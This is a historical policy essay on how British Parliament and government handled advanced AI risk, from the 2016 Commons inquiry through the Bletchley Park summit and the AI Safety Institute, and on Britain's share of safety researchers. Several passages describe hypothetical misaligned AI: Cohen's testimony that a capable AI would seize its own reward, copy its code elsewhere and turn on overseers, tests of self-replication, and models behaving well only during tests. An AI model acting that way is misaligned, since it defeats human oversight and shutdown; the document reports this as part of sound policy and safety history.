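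Robustness and alignment researchers read some of the same papers. Huang and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of alignment and robustness problems by researchers at Google and elsewhere, within a year or so of its publication. Langosco and colleagues cited early work on misleading images that Huang's team also used, but not Huang's own paper. Nobody seems to have counted such citations systematically. Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between safety and ethics research, using joint authorship because they thought citations too noisy. They counted both robustness and alignment as "safety", so their figures can't show how far apart those two were.

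Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want a broader idea of AI safety that covers both, citing shared vocabulary and shared technical problems. The misread stop sign and the ignored coin support their view, since both systems failed on inputs unlike their training data. But verification can only check a system against a specification. Kwiatkowska's method could find the altered sign because everyone agrees that a stop sign with a scratch is still a stop sign. It could not have caught the CoinRun failure until somebody thought to ask what the agent would do if the coin moved.

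## What did Parliament and government do about advanced AI before 2023?

In a 2016 inquiry into AI, MPs heard from assurance researchers and from people who worried about superintelligence, and they mostly took up the assurance researchers' concerns. For the next five years, ministers and parliamentary committees wrote far more about bias, privacy and jobs than about machines that might escape control. In September 2021 the government wrote that it took the risk from misaligned AGI seriously, but it did not back this with large sums until 2023.

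### The "Terminator" question

According to *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the committee had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The committee then looked into the subject itself. It received 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind.

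At a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in May 2016, the Labour MP Graham Stringer half apologised for asking what he called the "Terminator" question, whether AI might get out of control. One witness, Dr Buckingham, replied that science fiction distracts people from the effects on jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, an AI professor, thought nobody in the room would face the danger in their lifetime. Stringer pointed out that the witnesses were not ruling it out. Professor Nelson, who spoke for the research councils, answered that good regulation would prevent such scenarios. This was too optimistic, because regulators can prevent a failure only if they know how to detect it, and Nelson agreed that scientists could not yet verify systems that learn.

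Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence next. He told the MPs that experts on average expected an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. Those figures resemble the results of Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose respondents leaned towards people trying to build AGI. Cotton-Barratt thought it was too early to answer the long-term questions and did not ask for laws on superintelligence. He advised MPs to write rules for present systems that would still work if AI became much more powerful. He also said it would normally be too early to study the safety of a technology nobody had built, but that AI might change society so much that researchers should start anyway.

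In their report that October, the MPs gave AGI one paragraph in the introduction. They wrote that it did not yet exist and that experts disagreed about when, or whether, it would. They quoted the warning by Hawking and others that dismissing it as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake ever", but made no recommendation specifically about AGI. They discussed safety under the heading "Verification and validation", where they briefly mentioned DeepMind and Oxford's research on agents that don't resist interruption. They also drew on Michael Osborne of Oxford, who said in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) that researchers had put performance ahead of understanding their algorithms.

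FHI and CSER had more success with their proposal for a commission. With two allied groups, they suggested modelling it on the one led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to draw up principles and advise ministers on any regulation needed to limit AI's progress. They thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector.

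The MPs also concluded that Britain was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI. Cotton-Barratt had told them so, citing his own institute and the two Cambridge centres. He had an interest in the answer, but he was probably right about academic centres. His evidence concerned researchers and did not show that the government was well prepared.

The government replied to the *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament). The next day the Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's promise to draw on experts when choosing principles and regulation. Ministers did not create the standing commission.

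### "Far more mundane"

The House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. In its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), the committee wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed superintelligent machines, but judged the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

The peers limited their report to narrow AI, meaning systems that each do a specific task, because there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI. They relied on written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. His judgement was reasonable in April 2018, when a program that played Go could do nothing else. But slow progress showed only that any danger from AGI was probably not close, and the peers treated it as a reason to leave that danger out of the report. They could have followed Cotton-Barratt's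 advice to prepare for fast progress without predicting it.

*Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a blog post from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, criticised this omission within days and cited Hawking. In January 2026 a member of the Lords quoted the government's AI Security Institute on the possibility of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

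CSER's researchers had sent the committee evidence. In the summary, Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, began with AI's benefits and argued that their distribution mattered as well as their size. The peers took up several of the Cambridge researchers' concerns:

- They cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by CSER, FHI and others, on criminals who might automate personalised fraudulent emails. They recommended that funders require AI researchers to explain how others might misuse their work and how they would prevent it.
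- After visiting CFI, they repeated its researchers' warning that countries might neglect safety in an AI arms race.

The peers therefore accepted the argument behind FHI's race model, that rivals cut corners, but not its assumption that the winner might build something nobody could control. *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, 2019 notes by someone who later campaigned for future generations, makes a similar point about how far the peers followed CSER.

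The peers also recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019, at which governments, companies, academics and civil society would agree a common framework for ethical AI. They thought Britain could not match American or Chinese spending but might lead on ethics, since the American government seemed uninterested and China was unlikely to limit its use of AI. The summit did not take place by then. Britain hosted an AI summit in 2023, but it focused on the safety of the most advanced systems, a subject the peers had largely set aside.

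The peers were most specific about weapons. The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Other governments mostly looked at whether a human chose the target. Under the British definition, a drone that selected and attacked targets by following fixed rules might not count as autonomous. The ministry could therefore truthfully promise not to build autonomous weapons while building weapons that most countries would call autonomous. The peers asked for a new definition within eight months.

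In its June 2018 reply to the Lords select committee's report on AI, the UK Government wrote at length about skills and employment. It promised £84 million for computing education and 450 new doctoral places, and argued from history that new technology creates new jobs. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER and a member of the Lords, spoke when the House debated the report that November. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) reproduces his speech. He said that academics and companies agreed on the need for "robust and beneficial" AI, the phrase from the open letter of 2015, but warned that the prospect of huge profits was already straining that agreement.

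### A centre for ethics and a joke about terminators

In 2018 the government founded the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government later explained that it had wanted a body to think deeply and advise ministers and regulators on uses of data and AI. This was the nearest it came to the commission that MPs had proposed, but the centre's focus on uses made it poorly suited to considering whether a system was too dangerous to build. The 2019 notes suggest that governments create ethics centres when they don't yet know what regulation they need.

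Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019 and spoke about AI at the United Nations that September. He asked whether it would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues credit him with turning attention back to the most extreme risks, but note that policy did not immediately follow. The joke may not have helped, since researchers had spent years trying to separate the subject from the Terminator film.

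Civil servants also had a practical reason to overlook distant risks. The National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible emergencies, covered events with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in Britain within five years. Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 190 every five years, roughly a hundred times the threshold. But if most of the risk lay after 2030, a register covering the five years from 2019 would miss it, however large it was. The 2019 notes recommended looking at least 20 years ahead and making a named minister responsible for each risk.

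Their writer nevertheless doubted that the government should officially recognise catastrophic risk from AI yet, because experts disagreed about it. By 2022 the writer no longer thought explicit recognition was necessary, and wanted rules on present AI that would not hinder the response if extreme risks appeared. Cotton-Barratt had given MPs much the same advice in 2016.

### The turn in 2021

The Covid pandemic gave officials a recent example of a disaster they had prepared for badly, and researchers on extreme risks used the opportunity. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a plan for making Britain safer from extreme risks. Ord, who led the writing with Angus Mercer, worked at FHI. Mercer, the think tank's chief executive, was an affiliate of CSER and had been a policy adviser in a cabinet minister's office.

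The House of Lords also held an inquiry into extreme risks. In *Three lines of defence*, Ord urged the committee to copy a structure companies use to manage risk. In a bank, for example, the staff who make loans are responsible for the risks they take, a central risk team sets limits and challenges them, and independent auditors check both. The proposal concerned how government is organised, so it could help with any danger, including one from AI, and a minister could adopt it without believing in superintelligence. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues explained how CSER defined and classified extreme risks, up to human extinction.

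In the National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, ministers said they wanted to make Britain "a global AI superpower" within ten years. Most of what they wrote about regulation concerned familiar subjects such as bias and transparency, but near the end they wrote that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. Ritchie and colleagues note that ministers also proposed future work on such dangers. "Non-aligned" is a term from alignment research, so someone who knew that literature probably influenced the text.

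Johnson quoted Ord at the United Nations the same month, in a speech about climate change. He repeated Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless teenager but left out the estimate that AI was the largest risk. A few days later, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) sent CSER's advice, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, to the Cabinet Office, which was preparing a national resilience strategy.

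### "Hypothetical" risks

In July 2022 the government set out a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. It proposed common principles for existing regulators to apply, favouring guidance and voluntary measures over new rules. Ritchie and colleagues quote its instruction to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". Ten months earlier, the government had said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence, which was hypothetical but also high.

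The government also decided to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That works for a program with one job, such as a tool that reads X-rays, which a medical regulator can check. It works less well if a hospital and a bank both build on the same general-purpose model, because the medical regulator would look at the first use, the financial regulator would look at the second, and neither would be responsible for testing the model before its release. Ministers kept this approach in their white paper of March 2023.

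### How much influence did the researchers have?

Researchers gave evidence to parliamentary committees, and Ord advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office. CSER helped run the parliamentary group for future generations, which gave MPs and peers a regular reason to discuss long-term risks. In 2018 the government agreed to second an official to a World Economic Forum centre in San Francisco, but the task was to study how governments should buy AI. The 2019 notes proposed more secondments between government and universities.

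The University of Cambridge says that CSER has led governments and companies worldwide to pay more attention to existential risks and to introduce measures against them. For Britain before 2023, there is more evidence of increased attention than of new measures. Researchers helped to get the arms race and misuse into the Lords report, and probably AGI into the National AI Strategy. No regulator gained powers over the development of advanced AI.

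The government missed an opportunity to fund AI safety research. According to the 2019 notes, 0.1% of the research councils' £3 billion annual budget (£3 million) could have paid for all the technical AI safety research then under way in the world. That estimate looks too low, since Open Philanthropy alone had offered FHI up to £4.5 million a year for work that included AI, but even ten times as much would have taken only 1% of the budget. The writer later became wary of government funding, fearing that grants labelled as safety research would make AI more powerful.

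Ministers had good reasons to put bias, privacy and jobs first. Google's photo app had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and newspapers had reported on DeepMind's access to NHS patients' records. Officials could investigate such harms and learn from them, but there was no superintelligence to study. Few of the witnesses who called for regulation could tell the Lords which rules they wanted. Work on present problems can also prepare regulators for later ones, because checking how a program reaches a medical diagnosis takes some of the skills needed to examine a more powerful system.

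This defence justifies the order of priorities, but not the neglect of the lowest one. A small team tracking progress in AI would have taken almost no resources from work on bias or privacy, and it could have told ministers when the judgement of 2018 was out of date. Without such a team, the government was still planning to regulate AI use by use when OpenAI released ChatGPT, four months after the July paper.

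## How did Britain come to host the Bletchley Park summit, and what did it settle?

In March 2023 British ministers thought it too early to regulate the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ten weeks later they announced an international summit on the dangers of those models. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and led to a joint statement, a plan for testing new models and an international scientific report, but participants took on no legal duties. Britain also turned its temporary AI taskforce into an institute.

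### "It could kill everyone"

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began a new inquiry into AI on 25 January 2023. Graham Stringer, who had half apologised for the "Terminator" question in 2016, was still a member. The first witnesses were Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, the Oxford researchers who had argued a few months earlier that very capable agents would take control of their own rewards.

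Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI posed a different class of risk, which was that "it could kill everyone". He compared rewarding an AI to training a dog with treats. The dog does what its owner wants until it finds the treat cupboard. Someone who tried to train a bear this way in the woods would probably lose the whole bag of treats. An AI strong enough to take its reward by force would do so, even if it had been obedient until then.

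Some of the MPs were unconvinced. Stephen Metcalfe asked why people couldn't just pull the plug. Cohen gave a version of Bostrom's treacherous turn, and added that the machine might first copy its code to another computer. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and changed the subject. Aaron Bell compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had looked closely at both and had dismissed only the fear about CERN. His answer overstated the agreement among experts, since surveys of AI researchers showed a wide range of views.

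Cohen wanted governments to outlaw only agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He also thought "running it through a bunch of tests" would not help much against a catastrophic failure. By the end of the year the government had chosen tests and rejected new laws.

Osborne was more worried about competition. He told the MPs that Google had said it would accept more risk when releasing AI because of pressure from OpenAI, and that companies and countries were already in an arms race. He took some hope from the control of nuclear weapons.

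### A white paper and a taskforce

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Skidelsky, *FrankenTech*, 2023). A week later the UK government published its white paper on AI regulation, in which it said it would be "premature" to take specific action on foundation models, which are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of data and that companies can adapt to many tasks. Ministers feared that early rules would stifle innovation.

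Ministers knew that their approach left a gap. They wrote that a large language model was unlikely to fall within the remit of any single regulator, and that a defect in a model could quickly affect every product built on it. One possible remedy was to require companies to report any model above a certain size, judged by the computing power used to train it, which is easier to measure than data or talent. Ministers asked for views on the idea but did not adopt it.

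CSER's *Response AI regulation white paper* points out that ministers had cited research from both Cambridge centres, including *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Tech Monitor, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised ministers for writing so little about general-purpose models. The researchers had made ministers aware of the risks but had not changed the ministers' decisions.

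In April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, argued in the Financial Times that companies should stop racing to build what he called God-like AI. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) quotes his fear of "a force beyond our control or understanding". He praised Anthropic, in which he owned a few shares, for having 42% of its team working on alignment in 2021, but thought it was "locked in the same race". In the extract on the EA Forum, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, he called for significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN. He also suggested that officials question AI executives under oath about when they expected to build God-like AI. He doubted that any of this would happen before a catastrophe.

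Ministers had different priorities that month. On 24 April they gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it would build "sovereign" national capability and encourage public services and businesses to adopt safe and reliable models. The money was for infrastructure and public procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They called safety the greatest capability Britain could develop, but presented it mostly as a way to win customers' trust.

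### Two weeks in early summer

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Ministers had previously mentioned the long-term risk of misaligned AGI once, near the end of a 2021 strategy paper.

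All three executives signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published within the week. The signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, put their number at more than 350. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* notes.

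A sceptic could read the statement as advertising, since it implied that the companies' products were immensely powerful. The executives could also expect rules on dangerous AI to burden smaller rivals more than their own companies. These motives explain the executives' signatures better than that of Bengio, a university professor. Sunak shared the statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, repeated reports that he was leaning towards revising the white paper, then two months old.

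On 7 June Sunak announced the summit on his way to see President Biden. Five years earlier, the Lords had proposed a global summit in London on AI ethics. In the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers cited the previous week's extinction warning. They argued that Britain should be the host because its AI industry ranked third in the world and employed 50,000 people, and because leaving the European Union let the country act faster. When reporters asked why America should listen to a "mid-sized nation", Sunak replied that the mid-sized country happened to be a global leader in AI (Verdict, 2023).

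### How the taskforce turned to safety

Eleven days later Sunak appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce. The government required him to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for those models. It had put someone who wanted to slow the race in charge of money meant to help Britain compete, and its description of the taskforce's job changed over the following months.

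| Date in 2023 | Name | Purpose given by the government |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Foundation Model Taskforce | Build British capability and spread the use of safe, reliable models |
| 18 June | Foundation Model Taskforce | Research safety before the summit, and still seize the opportunities |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluate the risks of the most capable models |
| 2 November | AI Safety Institute | Test new models and research AI safety |

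The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also records the companies' promise to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The promise was voluntary, like almost everything the taskforce relied on.

Hogarth's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), shows how little expertise the state had. When he arrived in June, the technology department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April and had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later the research team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and by 30 October it had 150, according to Hogarth (2023). Total years of experience is an odd measure of a team because it doesn't reflect what the team has found, but the increase does show that the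 government could hire scarce people quickly when it tried.

Several of the taskforce's researchers came from British universities. Yarin Gal, who had helped show how to get a rough measure of a neural network's uncertainty, became research director and kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, whose Cambridge group studied alignment, helped plan the research before the summit. The taskforce also hired the security firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in verifying safety-critical systems, led the work. Assurance and alignment researchers had mostly worked separately in universities, and the taskforce gave them the same models to examine.

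Another partner, ARC Evals, was an American non-profit that tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers and adapt there. Metcalfe had called this prospect unrealistic in January. The taskforce also worked with the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

Hogarth announced seven members of an advisory board. Bengio sat on it with Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on training AI from human comparisons. Three members came from national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organise the summit. None of the seven was known mainly for work on discrimination or workers' rights, but Hogarth recruited the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project to design tests of models' effects on society.

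Hogarth argued that somebody neutral had to test the models, or companies would be "marking their own homework". The taskforce was more neutral than the companies, but it hired researchers from DeepMind and Microsoft. It also relied on companies' goodwill for access, because Hogarth could not compel them to hand over a model.

### Should governments license frontier AI?

In July a group led by GovAI proposed giving governments that power. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They thought such models needed special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and misuse is hard to prevent after release.

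They regarded self-regulation by companies as only a first step. *Frontier AI Regulation* sets out four safety standards:

- Developers assess a model's risks before they release it.
- Outsiders examine how the model behaves.
- Developers use the results to decide whether and how to release it.
- Developers keep watching after release and respond to what they learn.

To enforce such standards, Anderljung and colleagues considered giving powers to supervisory authorities and requiring developers to hold a licence.

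FHI's race model gives a rough idea of what a licence could do. In its example of two bitter rivals who know neither their own capability nor each other's, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator refused a licence to any team with a safety level below 0.8, both would choose exactly 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%.

If the regulator controlled only one team, the other would choose a safety level of about 0.69. The chance of disaster would be about 27%, still far below 50%, but the regulated team would win only 39% of the races. A government that wants its own companies to win may therefore hesitate to regulate first. The calculation also assumes that a regulator can measure safety, which nobody could do reliably in 2023.

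Opponents objected that licensing might protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and inspections, from small competitors and from people who publish models for anyone to use. Some of the proposal's writers worked for OpenAI and other companies that would need licences, which made this objection harder to dismiss. Supporters could answer that very few organisations built such models, as ministers had noted in the white paper, and that a licence need not affect anybody else.

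It is also hard to say which models need a licence. Under the definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a regulator would need to know whether a model might be dangerous before anyone had tested it. Computing power is a usable substitute, since officials can check it before training starts. But engineers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed limit goes out of date.

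Ministers picked a different definition of frontier AI. The Government Office for Science (2023) used it in a discussion paper for the summit, written with help from more than 50 experts. It covered general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". Because that standard moves with the technology, the definition works well for choosing what to test next but suits a law badly. A model able to help a terrorist make a virus would stop being frontier AI when better models appeared, though it would be just as useful to the terrorist.

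GovAI probably influenced the taskforce. The taskforce renamed itself two months after the proposal came out, and Jade Leung, a co-author, joined it that year. But officials were already writing about "frontier" systems in June, so the proposal did not introduce them to the term. The government adopted the vocabulary and the testing but not the licence.

### Who should come?

In a speech on 26 October, Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023). He quoted the extinction statement with approval, then said people did not need to be "losing sleep" over that risk. Both remarks can be right, since people can guard against a risk without expecting it to happen, as in Price's seat belt comparison.

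The invitation to China caused the sharpest dispute. In June ministers had written about working with "likeminded allies" and an open, democratic international system, which seemed to leave China out. Sunak invited it anyway and argued that no serious strategy for AI could ignore one of the leading AI powers. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation because she did not trust China to keep any agreement.

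A laboratory in China could cause a disaster as easily as one in California, and the Chinese government is much less likely to adopt precautions that others agreed without it. Truss's objection to inviting China would have been strong if the summit had been about sharing secrets or relying on promises. In the end the organisers compromised. China took part on the first day, when governments issued a general statement, but not in the second day's agreement on testing.

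Vice-President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. Ursula von der Leyen attended for the European Union and Giorgia Meloni for Italy, while King Charles appeared by video. The company guests included Altman, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who had pressed for outside oversight at DeepMind and now ran another AI company. The taskforce opened the meeting by demonstrating what models could do.

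### What the participants agreed

On 1 November the governments issued the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's official list of signatories, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 28 countries and the European Union. Other counts differ. Ritchie and colleagues write of 27 countries in attendance, and Hogarth's team later counted 28, including the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

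The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse by people or through loss of control over systems that are not aligned with human intent. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. America and China both signed, endorsing the central concern of a field that had been almost entirely outside universities 18 years earlier. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and its mild wording made signing easier, as it had with the open letter of 2015.

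The governments promised so little that any of them could do nothing after signing the declaration and still not break it. They resolved to cooperate, to support a network of scientific research and to meet again in 2024. They agreed that companies building powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but named no minimum standard and no penalty. The declaration uses "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times. Each country would write its own policies, and all recognised that rules should be friendly to innovation.

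The next day a smaller group agreed a plan for testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The group accepted that governments should help test new models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. The governments said they "plan" to invest in testing, work towards shared methods and pass results to other countries where they safely can.

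The testing agreement had two main limits. Governments agreed to see that models developed in their own countries were tested. Eight of the ten companies were American and one was French, so Britain was mainly responsible for Google DeepMind. The participants also left open what should happen if a test found something dangerous. The company would still decide whether to release the model, unless a national law gave someone else that decision, and Britain had no such law.

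The tests could find only certain problems. If a model gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the examiner knows that it can. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because a better prompt might have drawn out the right one. A model that behaves well only during tests is harder to catch. That was one reason to fund research into better tests, which was half of the new institute's job.

The institute's first task was to prepare tests for the models that companies would release in 2024. By February the UK government could report that it had begun testing advanced models before release, so the companies had kept their promise at least in part.

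The countries present also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) describes the report's purpose as building a shared understanding of what frontier AI can do and how it might go wrong. This modest promise may have been one of the summit's more useful results, because governments can hardly agree on rules if they disagree about the facts.

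### The critics

More than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaigners signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They thought the government had given big technology companies too much say and had left out people already affected by AI, such as workers hired and fired by software. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was milder, and called on governments to deal with immediate harms to lives and livelihoods as well as concerns about existential risk.

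Ministers had some answers. The declaration has a paragraph on fairness, bias and privacy, and Computer Weekly quotes Sunak's promise that the new institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. In a statement published by UK Parliament, ministers said they had gathered views from hundreds of British organisations and people before the summit. They could also argue that regulators already dealt with unfair hiring, while nobody dealt with models that might help make a virus.

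The last argument is a good defence of a narrow summit only if the existing regulators do their job, and the government had given them principles to apply but no new powers. The promise on bias lasted only until 2025, when ministers renamed the institute and said that it would not focus on bias or free speech.

The charge of company influence is partly true, but the influence was hard to avoid. Companies had the models, the computers and most of the people who understood them, so a government that excluded the companies would have learned little. Bengio and the taskforce's security officials had no company to protect. However, the companies' main concession was access that they could withdraw. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, report a similar worry about the institutes that followed, whose close work with industry has been productive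 but might affect their impartiality.

The lack of a law was the most serious failing. In an interim report before the summit, MPs warned that the pace of innovation could leave regulation irretrievably behind (SCL, *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI*, 2023). Sunak asked in his October speech how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". He said the £100 million for the taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. America's institute started with $10 million.

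Sunak's question is a fair objection to detailed rules on how to build AI, but a poor one to a duty to report large models or hand them over for testing, because a government can require information to understand something. Ministers had themselves floated a reporting duty in March. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety results with the American government. A new president revoked it in January 2025, which shows the weakness of rules without legislation. But for more than a year, American officials had a right to information that British officials could only ask for.

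The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history in 2025.

### What lasted

The institute survived a change of government and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. It still studies loss of control. Other governments copied it, and by October 2024 Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with similar bodies, including the United States, Japan and Canada. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers.

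Bengio's report appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) credits 100 AI experts, with advisers nominated from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. A second edition followed in early 2026.

The summits continued, though "safety" soon dropped out of their names. South Korea hosted one in Seoul in May 2024. France's "AI Action Summit" in Paris in 2025 gave more attention to innovation. India held an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

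## Why did the second centre form in Britain?

Two founders mattered most. Nick Bostrom opened an institute at Oxford in 2005, and Demis Hassabis kept DeepMind in London when its main early investor wanted it in California. Effective altruism, which also started in Oxford, then supplied recruits. The English language, American money, nearby universities and a government that acted quickly all helped, but Toronto, Montreal, Paris and Zurich had several of the same advantages yet few safety organisations by 2023.

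### Was Britain second?

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety researchers by place. The best substitute is *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), which lists organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI and estimates how many full-time researchers each employed. It mostly omits locations, so the table below assigns each organisation to the place where it had its main office.

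| Place | Technical researchers | Governance, strategy and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 114 | 18 | 132 |
| Britain | 51 | 32 | 83 |
| Prague | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Washington | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Elsewhere, or spread over several places | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| People outside the listed organisations | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Britain had about 30% of the researchers at the listed organisations, and the Bay Area had 48%. Britain led on governance and strategy, mostly because of GovAI and DeepMind. The list includes no organisation from Canada, France or Switzerland.

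These figures are rough. McAleese estimated that DeepMind had between 5 and 60 technical safety researchers, and cut the estimate for the two Cambridge centres from 15 people to 7 after a reader objected. But the lowest estimates for the British organisations add up to 38, three times the middle estimate for Prague. Britain therefore appears to rank second, although the 90 people outside the listed organisations could change the size of the gap.

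Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated the worldwide total at about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000. One of the three methods Hilton averaged used McAleese's list, so the agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks.

Surveys of effective altruists rank countries in a similar order, though they count possible recruits rather than researchers. Rethink Priorities, which runs the movement's survey, found in 2020 that 39% of respondents lived in the United States, 14% in Britain, 7% in Germany and 4% in Canada. Relative to its population, Britain had nearly twice as many respondents as the United States. The Bay Area had 6.3% of all respondents and London 5.6%, but by 2022 London was ahead.

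Britain ranks lower in published papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), an American research group, trained a machine-learning model to find papers on anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 American papers from 2019 to 2024, 6,772 Chinese, 2,588 German and 2,471 British. Britain comes third if only highly cited papers count. ETO acknowledges in *Still a drop in the bucket* that its definition is very broad and the model makes mistakes. Most of these papers have little to do with machines escaping human control. Britain was second in the study of catastrophic risk from AI, but third or fourth in AI safety as a whole.

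### Taking away the founders

DeepMind had 30 of Britain's 83 researchers. FHI and its two offshoots had another 24. The offshoots were GovAI and Aligned AI, a start-up co-founded by FHI's Stuart Armstrong. Without these four organisations Britain would have had 29 researchers, still more than Prague but less than a quarter of the Bay Area's number.

This sum probably understates the founders' importance, because other people came to work near them. CSER relied on an FHI manager to get started, and Armstrong worked with DeepMind on machines that don't resist being switched off. If newcomers to a field choose places in proportion to the number of people already there, a place that starts with three people will, on average, keep three-quarters of the field against a place that starts with one, however large the field becomes. Early accidents can therefore have lasting effects. In the 2019 survey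 of effective altruists, the seaside town of Blackpool had ten respondents, as many as Hong Kong, because a supporter had opened a hotel there for people working on the movement's projects.

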